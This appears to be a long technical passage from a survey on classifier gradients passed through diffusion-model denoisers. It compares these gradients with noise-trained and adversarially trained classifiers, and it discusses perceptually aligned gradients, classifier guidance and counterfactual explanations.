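Before running the comparisons, they chose σ = 0.5, and 1.2 for ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels, because the estimated score looked best at those noise levels. They summed over classes because the diffusion model for CIFAR-10 receives no class label. The pattern of results was the same when they repeated the test with a class-conditional model and the gradient for a single class. They used the measure to compare classifiers with different amounts of robustness training, and none of these classifiers had a denoiser in front.

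Comparing a denoised classifier's gradient with the score raises two problems. The first is where to evaluate the score. At a noisy copy x₀ + δ, a good denoiser returns roughly x₀, so the score is roughly −δ/σ², which is the added noise with its sign reversed and looks like static. Even a through-denoiser gradient that perfectly resembled the image would match it poorly. The score has to be evaluated at the clean image, where D(x₀) − x₀ contains the edges and textures that the denoiser would smooth away.

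The more serious problem is that the test becomes partly circular. The through-denoiser gradient passes through J, a derivative of D, and the score is also computed from D. If the same diffusion model supplies both, what it has learned about images will affect both sides of the comparison.

For example, suppose that pictures are Gaussian with 1,000 colour values, with variance 1 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the other 990, and let σ be 0.5. A random vector has about 1% of its squared length in the ten high-variance directions before multiplication by J, and more than 99.9% afterwards. The score at a typical clean picture has about 80% of its squared length in the same ten directions. J therefore moves a random vector into the directions that contain most of the score, without using a classifier. The two vectors may still point in different directions within those ten dimensions, but LPIPS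 would probably improve because it responds to texture as well as to exact values.

Using a second diffusion model to estimate the score would remove errors specific to the first, but the overlap in this example would remain because every good diffusion model estimates the same score. A fairer test would also measure the similarity for random vectors passed through J and count only the classifier gradient's similarity above that baseline.

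The score of an unconditional model also contains nothing about the class. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) uses a more specific reference, the class-conditional score minus the unconditional one. As in the formula for classifier guidance, this difference is the gradient of the class log-probability for noisy pictures. Tweedie's formula turns it into

∇ₓ log p_σ(c | x) = (D_c(x) − D(x)) / σ²

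where D_c(x) is the average of only those candidate clean pictures that belong to class c. The noisy picture cancels out of the difference, so this reference works at noisy copies too. It is also closely related to the through-denoiser gradient. If the classifier gives the correct class probabilities for clean pictures, and its probability for class c changes at the constant relative rate g across the candidates, the right-hand side is exactly Jg. A mismatch would then indicate that the classifier is wrong or that its probabilities change in a more complicated way.

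The paper uses medium noise levels. When the noise is weak, the two scores are almost identical and their difference shows nothing recognisable. When it is strong, the difference has little to do with the particular picture.

*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures how steady the gradient is, which is easier than measuring what it looks like. The researchers trained a small network on clean photographs of faces, then divided the change in its gradient between neighbouring noise levels by the change in the noisy picture. Putting a one-step denoiser in front of the network reduced this ratio substantially. But J usually shortens the gradient, which lowers the ratio even if the gradient's direction is just as erratic.

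*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing only the gradients' directions. They generated synthetic pictures of sports balls and tracked the angle between successive gradients. Without the denoiser, successive gradients were almost perpendicular, as unrelated vectors would be. With it, they were much better aligned, especially towards the end of generation. J may not be the only reason, because successive noisy pictures have similar denoised versions, so the classifier receives nearly the same input each time and g itself changes less. Successive gradients can also be aligned without looking like the image.

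### Controls that would separate the classifier from the denoiser

A gradient taken through the denoiser combines a vector from the classifier with a matrix from the denoiser. Researchers could replace one and keep the other to find out which makes the gradient resemble the image.

| Control | What stays the same | If the gradient still looks like the image |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a random vector through J | noisy picture, denoiser | the resemblance doesn't require a classifier |
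| Randomise the classifier's weights | noisy picture, denoiser, classifier architecture | the resemblance doesn't depend on what the classifier learned |
| Change the target class | everything except the class | see whether the highlighted features change with the class |
| Replace the denoiser | noisy picture, classifier | the resemblance doesn't depend on that particular denoiser |

The random vector should have the same length as g. Shuffling the pixels of g also works well, because it preserves the distribution of values too. Passing two random vectors through J can produce outputs that both look like the photograph but are numerically unrelated, so it makes sense to report correlations between the gradients as well as show them.

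Adebayo and colleagues made the second control well known in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of trained networks and checked whether the maps meant to explain the networks' decisions changed. Some barely changed. Srinivas and colleagues cite this work to warn that judging explanations by their looks has favoured methods whose maps are striking but independent of the model. A denoiser increases this danger because it adds structure from a network that has no information about the classifier.

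Changing the target class needs some care with the choice of output. The gradient of a log-probability is

∇ log p(c) = ∇z_c − Σⱼ p(j) ∇zⱼ

where z_c is the class score for c before conversion to a probability. If the classifier is almost certain that it has been given a dog, the gradient for "cat" is close to ∇z_cat − ∇z_dog and the gradient for "truck" is close to ∇z_truck − ∇z_dog. Both contain the dog term. If the three class-score gradients are unrelated and equally long, the gradients for cat and truck have a cosine similarity of 0.5 before J does anything. Researchers who want to know whether J makes all classes look alike should therefore use the class scores.

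For the last control, a Gaussian blur would be an informative replacement. Its Jacobian is the same for every picture, so any structure specific to the photograph would have to come from g. If blurring g worked as well as the diffusion model, the posterior covariance would be an unnecessarily elaborate explanation. A diffusion model trained only on faces would test whether the denoiser instead inserts features from its own training data.

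Sastry and colleagues ran none of these four controls. The closest evidence comes from research with a different purpose.

### Evidence from counterfactual explanations

A visual counterfactual explanation is an altered version of a picture that the classifier assigns to a different class. The alteration should be small, realistic and recognizable to people. Following an off-the-shelf classifier's own gradient usually flips the prediction with changes that look like noise or that nobody can see, so several groups have used diffusion models to make the changes meaningful.

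In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) add noise to an ImageNet picture and then gradually denoise it. At each step, they push the picture along the classifier's gradient for the target class, taken through the denoiser, while another term keeps the picture close to the original. The diffusion model receives no class label, so all information about the target must come from the classifier.

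With a Swin transformer that had no robustness training, this produced hardly any visible change. In one example, meant to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the Swin gave "weevil" a probability of 0.99 for a picture without meaningful weevil features. When Augustin and colleagues put an adversarially trained ResNet-50 behind the same denoiser, the changes were visible and realistic. They attribute the difference to noisier and less meaningful gradients in classifiers without robustness training, and note that denoising the picture first doesn't solve the problem.

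In effect, this is a control that swaps the classifier and keeps the denoiser. Its outcome is hard to square with the idea that J makes any classifier's gradient meaningful. It doesn't directly contradict the pictures of Sastry and colleagues, though, for three reasons:

- Their ViT had trained on denoised pictures and the Swin had not.
- They stretched the contrast of their gradients. A gradient can have recognisable structure when stretched, and the classifier may still need so little of it to change its prediction that nobody can see the result.
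- They used one fairly strong noise level, whereas the counterfactual method continues down to almost no noise. There J is close to the identity matrix and lets speckle through, so the last steps could change the prediction in the way an ordinary adversarial attack does.

None of these explanations has been tested against the others, and the illustration for the Swin consists of two pictures.

Augustin and colleagues' remedy also suggests that the off-the-shelf gradient contributed little visible structure. They compute a second through-denoiser gradient with the adversarially trained classifier and rotate it until it is within 30 degrees of the first. If the two start more than 30 degrees apart, the rotated gradient has 75% of its squared length along the off-the-shelf classifier's gradient and 25% at right angles to it, in a direction supplied by the robust classifier. Adding this perpendicular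 component was enough to turn nearly invisible changes into realistic ones. They used the same remedy for ConvNeXt and EfficientNet, two other leading classifiers of the time, because neither had perceptually aligned gradients.

They also had 20 people judge finished counterfactuals, and the participants found meaningful changes in 62.0%. But the comparison used the adversarially trained classifier, so it gives little evidence about off-the-shelf ones.

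Later results are mixed. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) builds adversarial attacks through a diffusion model, on the hypothesis that the model suppresses high-frequency changes. It reports meaningful alterations without modifying the classifier, regardless of the classifier's robustness. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also does without a robust helper classifier, but it prunes the classifier's gradient and restricts the changes to a region that a separate explanation method selects.

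*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) warns that gradients computed from the one-step estimate may be misaligned with the true ones, since the estimate only approximates the final picture. *FiRe* (2026) similarly says that errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable in FastDiME, a counterfactual method that uses the one-step estimate to save time. Both concerns are about how closely the estimate matches a fully denoised picture, which is not the standard that matters for a denoised classifier. The classifier's actual input there is the one-step estimate, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the pipeline whether or not the two pictures match.

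*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), which introduced FastDiME's predecessor, DiME, comes closest to a test without a classifier. It compares guided pictures with those the diffusion model produces alone from the same noisy starting point. It also finds that guidance works better when the classifier receives clean pictures instead of noisy ones. However, DiME gets its clean pictures by denoising repeatedly, and the paper compares finished pictures, not gradients.

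None of Sastry and colleagues, Augustin and colleagues, or Vaeth and colleagues report passing a random vector through J or randomising the classifier's weights in their main experiments. They therefore have not yet measured how much of the visible structure in a through-denoiser gradient depends on the classifier.

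## Comparison with classifiers trained on noisy images

A classifier trained on noisy images takes the noisy image directly, without a denoiser. Training pushes its output towards the best possible class probability for each noisy image, so the gradient of that probability is a natural standard for judging the gradient taken through a denoiser. The two gradients are related, but they can differ a lot even if the denoiser is ideal and the ordinary classifier is right about every clean image.

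### Averaging before or after classifying

Let π(u) be the probability of class c for a clean picture u. A noise-trained classifier learns from noisy pictures labelled with the class of the clean original. Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy picture x, and the output with the lowest expected training loss is the average class probability over these candidates:

p_σ(c | x) = E[π(u) | x]

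The denoised classifier averages the candidates first and then classifies the average, which gives π(D(x)). Suppose the noise is so strong that half the candidates are huskies and half are tabby cats. An ideal noise-trained classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5. The denoised classifier receives a blurred mixture of the two animals, and its training on clean photographs does not determine its output for such a picture.

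The gradient of log p_σ(c | x) is the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score, as in classifier guidance, but a second expression for it is easier to compare with Jg. When x moves slightly, the probability of each candidate changes at the rate p(u | x)(u − D(x))/σ², as in the derivation of J. The average class probability therefore changes at the rate

∇ₓ p_σ(c | x) = (1/σ²) E[π(u)(u − D(x)) | x] = (1/σ²) Cov[u, π(u) | x]

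The covariance here is a vector with one entry per colour value. An entry is large if the candidates in which that value is high also tend to have a high class probability. Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021) prove a more general result in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*. For any quantity that depends on the noisy picture only through the clean one, the derivative of its average over the candidates is its covariance with the clean picture, divided by the noise variance. Choosing the clean picture as the quantity gives J, and choosing the class probability gives the formula above. The proof assumes nothing about how the clean pictures are distributed, except that certain averages are finite.

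To get from here to the through-denoiser gradient, replace π by its straight-line approximation around the denoised picture:

π(u) ≈ π(D(x)) + ∇π(D(x))ᵀ(u − D(x))

The constant term drops out of the covariance, which leaves Cov[u | x] ∇π(D(x))/σ², or J∇π(D(x)). Under the same approximation, the average class probability is π(D(x)). Dividing by this probability turns ∇π into ∇ log π and gives Jg. The through-denoiser gradient is therefore a linearised version of the exact gradient, and the difference between them is the linearisation gap.

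### When the two gradients agree

The gap is zero if the class probability changes linearly across all the candidates. It is also small when the noise is weak enough, because the candidates then lie close together and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. A classifier whose gradient changes erratically between very similar images needs much weaker noise than a smooth one to keep the gap small.

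Gaussian data show what the approximation leaves out. The candidates are then normally distributed too, and a standard result called Stein's lemma turns the exact gradient into

∇ₓ p_σ(c | x) = J E[∇π(u) | x]

J appears here as well, but the exact formula averages the classifier's gradient over the candidates, while the through-denoiser gradient uses the classifier's gradient at a single point, the average candidate. Averaging the gradients would largely cancel speckle that varies from one candidate to the next, whereas with a single point only J can remove it.

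The covariance formula also limits the exact gradient. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a probability is at most ½. Along any direction v of length 1, the slope of p_σ(c | x) is therefore at most

√(vᵀJv) / (2σ)

So an ideal noise-trained classifier has almost no gradient in the directions that J suppresses. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the same difference pictures that make up Jg, which would explain why researchers also find perceptually aligned gradients in noise-trained classifiers used without a denoiser. The bound also limits the length of this gradient, but not the length of the through-denoiser gradient, because an off-the-shelf classifier can change arbitrarily fast at the denoised picture.

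### An example with two possible pictures

Dytso and colleagues use an example small enough to work out by hand. The clean "picture" is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal probability. For this case the ideal denoiser is D(x) = tanh(x/σ²). With a noise variance of 0.25 that is tanh(4x), and its derivative is

J = 4(1 − tanh²(4x))

J is 4 at x = 0, where both clean values are equally likely, and about 0.005 at x = 1, where one of them is almost certain.

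For the class "the clean value is +1", an ideal noise-trained classifier gives the probability (1 + tanh(4x))/2. The gradient of its log-probability is 4(1 − tanh(4x)), which equals 4 at x = 0. A classifier applied to the denoised value z instead outputs sigmoid(kz), where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and k sets how sharply the output switches between the classes. At z = 0, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to z is k/2, and multiplying by J gives a gradient of 2k with respect to x.

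For k = 2 the result is 4, which is correct. For k = 10 it is 20, five times the correct value, even though this classifier is much better on clean data. It assigns a clean +1 to the correct class with probability 0.99995, compared with 0.88 for k = 2. The exact gradient depends only on the class probabilities at +1 and −1, the only values that occur in clean data, but the through-denoiser gradient at x = 0 depends on how steeply the classifier's output changes at zero, a value absent from its training data.

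| Noisy value x | J | Exact log-gradient | Through the denoiser, k = 2 | Through the denoiser, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0054 | 8.0 | 0.0094 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.0083 |
| 1 | 0.0054 | 0.0027 | 0.0013 | 0.0000025 |

The match for k = 2 at x = 0 is a coincidence. At x = −1 both versions give gradients that are far too small. The exact log-gradient is large there because the probability of +1 is tiny and grows by a large factor as x increases. But the denoised value stays close to −1, so the classifier's output hardly changes. Steering a picture from one class to another starts in a position like this, where the denoiser's output is close to the wrong class.

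If an image were a single number, only the size of the gradient could be wrong. A real picture has many directions, and if the gradient is five times too long in one and a hundred times too short in another, its overall direction changes too, along with the pattern people see.

### Training on denoised pictures closes the gap

In the two-point example, one classifier gives the exact gradient everywhere. Its probability of +1 is (1 + z)/2, which rises linearly from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = +1. Training on denoised values would also produce this classifier, because (1 + z)/2 is the true share of +1s among all cases in which the denoiser returns z.

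This holds beyond the example. At a fixed noise level, Bayes' rule gives the candidates the probabilities

p(u | x) ∝ p(u) exp(−|u|²/2σ²) exp(uᵀx/σ²)

Distributions of this form belong to an exponential family in which no two members have the same mean. An ideal denoiser returns the mean, so its output determines the whole distribution of candidates and loses no information about the class. A classifier perfectly trained on denoised images would therefore output p_σ(c | x), and its gradient through the denoiser would be exact. The linearisation gap arises because an off-the-shelf classifier processes the average of the candidates as if it were an ordinary photograph.

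In practice the information can be hard to extract. In the example, the denoiser returns 0.99933 at x = 1 and 0.99999 at x = 1.5. A network would have to respond to a difference in the fourth decimal place to tell the two inputs apart.

### Guidance classifiers with a denoised input

Sastry and colleagues tested how much a denoised input helps a classifier that guides image generation. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) had trained ImageNet classifiers for the same purpose in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They had to multiply the classifier's gradient by a factor above 1 before the classifier reliably recognised the intended class. A factor of 1 would give the right distribution of images for the class if the gradients and the score were exact, so the need for a larger factor suggests that trained networks only approximate them.

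Sastry and colleagues compared a classifier that received only the noisy image with their "denoising-augmented" classifier, which they trained to take both the noisy and the denoised image as input. Their classifier is therefore neither an off-the-shelf classifier nor one that receives only the denoised image.

All the accuracies are low because they were measured on test pictures with a random amount of noise, up to the point where almost nothing of the picture remains. Image quality was measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures in the feature space of an image classifier; lower is better. The inception score is higher, and therefore better, when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently and they cover many classes.

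| | CIFAR-10, noisy input only | CIFAR-10, both inputs | ImageNet, noisy input only | ImageNet, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 54.79 | 57.16 | 33.78 | 36.11 |
| FID | 2.81 | 2.34 | 5.44 | 5.24 |
| Inception score | 9.59 | 9.88 | 194.48 | 201.72 |

The denoised picture is computed from the noisy one, so it contains no new information, and an ideal noise-trained classifier would gain nothing from it. Sastry and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to underfitting, a known problem when networks train on noisy pictures. The denoiser has already learned much about natural pictures, and the classifier can use its output instead of learning the same things again.

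Replacing the noisy picture with zeros lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 50.1%, while replacing the denoised picture lowered it to chance. This shows that a network trained on both comes to depend mostly on the denoised picture. Noisy pictures are still useful, since the other classifier reached 54.79% from them alone.

The CIFAR-10 results are the more convincing of the two. Besides the lower FID, the generated pictures matched their intended classes better. Within each class, precision rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and coverage from 0.71 to 0.77. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that fall among the real ones, and coverage is roughly the share of real pictures that have a generated one nearby.

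The ImageNet comparison has several weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues used Dhariwal and Nichol's released noise-trained classifier as the baseline, then trained it for another 50,000 steps with the denoised input added to make the new classifier. Some of the improvement may come from the additional training. The ImageNet diffusion model also received the class label, so the classifier only refined pictures that already belonged to roughly the right class. Precision and recall didn't change, and a variant of FID that is more sensitive to spatial layout got slightly worse, from 5.32 to 5.37. The paper reports the baseline's FID as 5.44 in one place and 5.46 in another. It also reports an FID of 5.34 for a noise-trained classifier whose modified training loss discourages overconfident predictions, so that change achieves about half the improvement without the denoised input.

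Sastry and colleagues also show the two classifiers' gradients side by side, for ImageNet pictures at timestep 300 and for CIFAR-10, with the same contrast enhancement applied to both. They describe the denoising-augmented classifier's gradients as more structured and closer to the clean picture. This comparison, made by eye, suggests that a denoiser can improve on the gradients of a real noise-trained network. That is compatible with the theory, which rules out improvement only over an *ideal* noise-trained classifier. But the denoising-augmented classifier was trained on denoised pictures, so it could have learned to close part of the linearisation gap, which an off-the-shelf classifier has had no chance to do.

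### Off-the-shelf classifiers as guides

Researchers who guide diffusion models would like to use off-the-shelf classifiers, because a classifier trained on noisy images has to be trained for the noise of a particular diffusion model. Their experiments come closest to directly testing how the gradients of an ordinary classifier, taken through a one-step denoiser, compare in use with those of a noise-trained classifier.

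In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues guided a diffusion model towards baseballs on their synthetic sports-ball pictures. They trained the same small network twice, once on clean pictures and once on noisy ones. The clean-trained network classified 99.2% of clean pictures correctly but only 26.7% of noisy ones, where chance is 25%. The noise-trained network reached 64.1% on noisy pictures, many of which show nothing recognisable. The diffusion model received no class label, so the classifier was the only source of class information. They rescaled every gradient to a set length relative to the diffusion model's own step, so the results depend on the gradient's direction and not on how much J shortens it.

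They also tried smoothing the gradients over time with Adam, a method from neural-network training that keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales each entry by its typical size.

| Guidance gradient | Clean-trained: FID | Clean-trained: share classified as baseball | Noise-trained: FID | Noise-trained: share classified as baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the noisy picture | 126.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 96.9% |
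| Through the denoiser | 103.3 | 39.1% | 38.1 | 81.3% |
| At the noisy picture, with Adam | 127.5 | 15.6% | 26.6 | 92.2% |
| Through the denoiser, with Adam | 24.3 | 85.9% | 34.5 | 78.1% |

The clean-trained classifier's gradient was better when taken through the denoiser, but still far worse than the noise-trained classifier's gradient. It matched the noise-trained classifier's gradient only when combined with Adam. Adam alone did not help the clean-trained classifier, which makes sense if its gradients at noisy images contain little information to average.

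The denoiser worsened the results for the noise-trained classifier. Vaeth and colleagues suspect that the modifications too strongly regularise gradients that were already meaningful. Another reason, based on the theory, is that a noise-trained classifier already estimates the average class probability over the candidates, and feeding it the average candidate replaces that estimate with a different quantity.

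Each figure comes from only 64 generated pictures, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about six percentage points, and FID is unreliable. The guiding classifier was also used to score the results, which favours any gradient that exploits that classifier's weaknesses. The differences between 103 and 24, or between 39% and 86%, are too large to be due to chance, but the 2.3-point lead in FID over the noise-trained classifier is not meaningful.

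In their 2025 paper on non-robust classifiers, Vaeth and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of faces, which a small network classified by sex. The clean-trained network's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noise steps. With the usual pixel scaling, the end of that quarter corresponds to a σ of about 0.27 on the scale from 0 to 1, close to the weakest noise that Carlini and colleagues used for ImageNet certificates. Denoising the images before classifying them restored high accuracy over most of the range. The denoiser also made the gradients steadier, but they were still less steady than those of the noise-trained network. High accuracy on a denoised image evidently doesn't guarantee a good gradient there, which is consistent with the two-point example.

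A running average in which each new gradient counts for only 1% made up the difference over the first half of the noise range. This is a modest result, because such an average can hardly change between neighbouring steps. Adam, which had worked so well on the sports balls, made the gradients less steady at high noise levels. This casts some doubt on steadiness as a measure of how useful a gradient is.

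### Why averaging helps

The linearisation gap may explain why running averages work. The exact gradient depends on how the classifier behaves across all the candidates, but a single gradient through the denoiser samples that behaviour at only one point. Successive diffusion steps produce slightly different denoised pictures, so averaging their gradients samples more points. These pictures are not draws from the candidates for any one noisy picture, though, so the result is at best a crude substitute for the exact average.

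Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, similarly describe guidance with off-the-shelf networks as moving the average over candidates inside the loss function. They cite an earlier proof that the result doesn't approximate the exact gradient in general. To explain why the guidance still works, they prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, each small step along the gradient reduces the loss by some fixed fraction.

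That guarantee is weak for images. The fraction is proportional to the square of the smallest eigenvalue of the posterior covariance, which is close to zero for natural images because the candidates barely vary in most directions. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a good image. Shen and colleagues used an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 to guide an ImageNet diffusion model towards "indigo bird", and the loss ended up low in both the successful and the failed example they show. In the failed one, the guidance lowered the classifier's loss without producing the bird, much as an adversarial attack would.

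They attribute this to a lack of smoothness. If a loss has absolute value at most C, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ cannot change faster than about 0.8C/σ per unit of distance, however abruptly the loss changes. Shen and colleagues present this as a property of noise-trained classifiers, but strictly it applies to an average over fresh noise added to the input, as in randomized smoothing. A noise-trained classifier instead averages over possible clean versions of its input. For an ideal noise-trained classifier, the covariance formula above gives a bound that depends on σ in a similar way.

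An experiment to show the effect started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" (the ImageNet name for a rooster) or "goldfinch", using each classifier without a diffusion model. The accumulated gradients resembled the birds for the noise-trained classifier but not for the off-the-shelf ResNet-50. This comparison therefore shows what a classifier contributes before any denoiser filters its gradient.

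One could estimate the missing average directly by adding noise to many copies of the denoised picture, classifying them and averaging the results. Shen and colleagues argue that this fails for images. Independent noise on every pixel puts the copies on a thin shell around the denoised picture, where real candidates almost never lie. Real candidates differ in structured ways, such as the position of an edge. *DensePure* comes closer to the right average because each full run of the denoising process draws an approximate candidate, and the vote averages over the candidates' labels.

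Shen and colleagues instead average the gradient over altered versions of the denoised picture, which they shift, resize, recolour or partly cover. In the test without a diffusion model, ten such alterations were enough for the bird's colour and shape to emerge from the off-the-shelf ResNet-50. When they guided an ImageNet diffusion model with text, their full method scored 27.7 for agreement between text and picture, compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. A larger version of the guiding network computed these scores. The full method also adapts the step size, so the averaging may account for only part of the improvement.

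### An off-the-shelf classifier that beat a noise-trained one

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion about off-the-shelf classifiers in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*. They guided an ImageNet diffusion model at 128 × 128 pixels with a standard ResNet-50. With 10,000 generated pictures, FID was 8.61 when the ResNet received the noisy picture and 7.17 when it received the denoised one. The noise-trained classifier of Dhariwal and Nichol scored 8.27 in the same test. After several further changes and with 50,000 pictures, FID was 2.36 with the ResNet-50 and 2.19 with a larger ResNet-101, compared with 2.97 for the noise-trained classifier and 5.91 without guidance.

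Their algorithm, however, differentiates the class probability with respect to the denoised image and adds that gradient, g, directly to the sampling step without using J. The improvement from 8.61 to 7.17 therefore comes from evaluating the classifier on the denoised image and is not evidence for the through-denoiser gradient. The diffusion model in these experiments also received the class label, unlike the one in *GradCheck*, which may be why an off-the-shelf classifier's gradient was good enough without J or a running average.

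Ma and colleagues attribute their results to calibration, meaning how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. They report an average calibration error of 0.36 for noisy inputs and 0.28 for denoised ones. The noise-trained classifier was better calibrated during the last 50 of the 250 sampling steps, when little noise remains, and the ResNet was better calibrated before that. Using each classifier for the steps where it was better calibrated lowered FID to 6.94. The calibration figures are less reliable than the FIDs, because the paper gives errors of 0.28, 0.34 and 0.35 in different tables for what appears to be the same ResNet with the same FID of 7.17.

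A theorem in the paper shows that if a sequence of estimated probability functions approaches the true one, and all of them are smooth to a fixed degree, their log-gradients also approach the true log-gradient. Smoothness is essential because a ripple of height 0.001 that repeats about every 0.0006 units hardly affects a probability but changes its slope by up to 10. Calibration alone does not satisfy the theorem, since a classifier that gives each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.001 for every picture is perfectly calibrated but has a gradient of zero.

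The experiments support the importance of smoothness. Replacing the ResNet's activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth version lowered FID from 7.17 to 6.61 without retraining.

Another change, which modifies the log-probability, brought a larger gain. Ma and colleagues noticed that the guidance gradient shrinks towards the end of sampling. The log-probability of class c is the class score z_c minus a term that combines the scores of all classes. When the classifier is nearly certain of c, the gradients of the two parts cancel. Halving the scores inside the second term leaves about half of ∇z_c. In their tests this lowered FID from 6.20 to 5.27, although the resulting vector no longer estimates the exact noisy-image gradient. A lower FID therefore doesn't show that a gradient is closer to the exact one.

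In their pictures of the gradient during sampling, the gradient for a dog faded over the last 50 steps with the ordinary log-probability, but increasingly showed the dog's outline with the modified version. This gradient had not passed back through the denoiser, so an off-the-shelf classifier applied to a denoised picture can produce at least some recognisable structure before J has any effect.

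## Comparison with adversarially trained classifiers

A denoiser leaves the classifier's own gradient g as it is and filters it through J. Adversarial training changes g itself. For each training picture, an attack looks for the small change that raises the classification loss most, and the network then learns to classify the altered picture correctly. If L is the loss and ε the largest change allowed, training minimises the average of

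max L(x + δ) over all changes δ with |δ| ≤ ε

The usual attack takes several steps along the gradient of the loss and scales the total change back to length ε whenever it exceeds ε. For small ε, the worst change points along the gradient, so the maximum loss is about L(x) + ε|∇L(x)|. Adversarial training therefore works roughly like a penalty on the length of the gradient.

This penalty treats all directions in pixel space alike, whereas J mainly suppresses those in which natural pictures hardly vary. It is therefore surprising that adversarially trained classifiers have recognisable gradients at all. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found such gradients under randomized smoothing too, and suggested that robust classifiers may have them in general.

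### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues explain the effect by comparing a classifier's sensitivity to changes along the data manifold with its sensitivity to changes that leave it. Let f be one of the classifier's outputs, u a small random Gaussian change, and P⊥ the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to the manifold. A classifier is off-manifold robust if this ratio is small:

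E[(f(x + P⊥u) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

A second ratio, |P⊥∇f|² / |∇f|², is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. The two ratios become equal as the noise goes to zero (their Theorem 1). For a small change u, f(x + u) − f(x) is about ∇fᵀu, whose expected square is σ²|∇f|². The same calculation with P⊥u gives σ²|P⊥∇f|², and σ² cancels when the second is divided by the first.

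The theorem holds for any differentiable function, so it also applies to a denoised classifier. In the flat-manifold model of Chung and colleagues, J is an exact projection onto the manifold, so both ratios are zero regardless of which classifier follows the denoiser.

However, the ratios are relative, so they don't change when f is multiplied by 100, even though f becomes 100 times as sensitive in every direction. A classifier whose gradient lies entirely in the manifold can therefore still be easy to fool with changes along the manifold. The theorem also doesn't explain why training would make either ratio small.

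### Signal and background

Even a gradient that lies in the data manifold may highlight features unrelated to the class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore split each picture into a signal, the part that carries information about the label, and a distractor, the part independent of it. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same range of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

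Their Theorem 2 is that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies in the signal part alone. By Bayes' rule, that gradient is

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

If the background has the same distribution in every class, it contributes the same vector d to each gradient on the right. The probabilities add up to 1, so its total contribution is d − d = 0.

The paper's definition of a distractor isn't enough to guarantee this cancellation. Suppose two pixels are each black or white at random, and the class is whether they match. Either pixel alone is independent of the class, so either could count as the distractor, yet flipping it changes the class. The argument works if the signal and distractor are also independent within each class.

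Many datasets have no such split. Srinivas and colleagues point out that when the classes are many and varied, the background often carries information about the label, in which case everything is signal. They also hypothesize that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie in the signal part.

### Three regimes of robustness

To explain why a penalty that treats all directions alike would produce off-manifold robustness, Srinivas and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one for the gradient along the manifold and one for the gradient across it. They argue that the classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold, where training pictures differ, to tell the classes apart, but needs none across it, where there are no training pictures to distinguish. Training can therefore reduce off-manifold sensitivity without losing accuracy. They consider this argument plausible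 but acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

To test it, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training, training on noisy pictures and a direct penalty on gradient length. They varied the strength of each method and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures, to estimate the manifold's tangent space, which they gave 128 of the 3,072 dimensions. They then moved test pictures a fixed distance along or across this space and measured how much the class probabilities changed. They also compared the gradients with the score, using the LPIPS measure described earlier.

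The methods gave similar curves, which the paper divides into three regimes:

| Regime | Sensitivity across the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of the gradient to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high, but falling | roughly constant | high | low, but rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | below the sensitivity along it | roughly constant | still good | highest |
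| Excessive robustness | low | falling | drops steeply | falling |

More robustness training doesn't always give better-looking gradients, because once training suppresses the differences between natural pictures, the gradient loses the features that made it recognisable. A denoiser can also remove too much, since very strong noise makes J nearly the same for every picture.

The crossover into the middle regime shows only that the gradient is better aligned with the estimated manifold than a random vector would be. There are 23 times as many directions across the manifold as along it, so about 96% of a random vector's squared length points off it. The two sensitivities to small changes of equal length are equal when the gradient has that same share off the manifold. How closely the gradient aligns with the manifold depends on the gap between the two curves.

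Another weakness of the similarity curve for CIFAR-10 is that it uses the sum of the ten class-score gradients. This sum has no bearing on the predictions, because adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The single-class version of the test is better evidence about classification.

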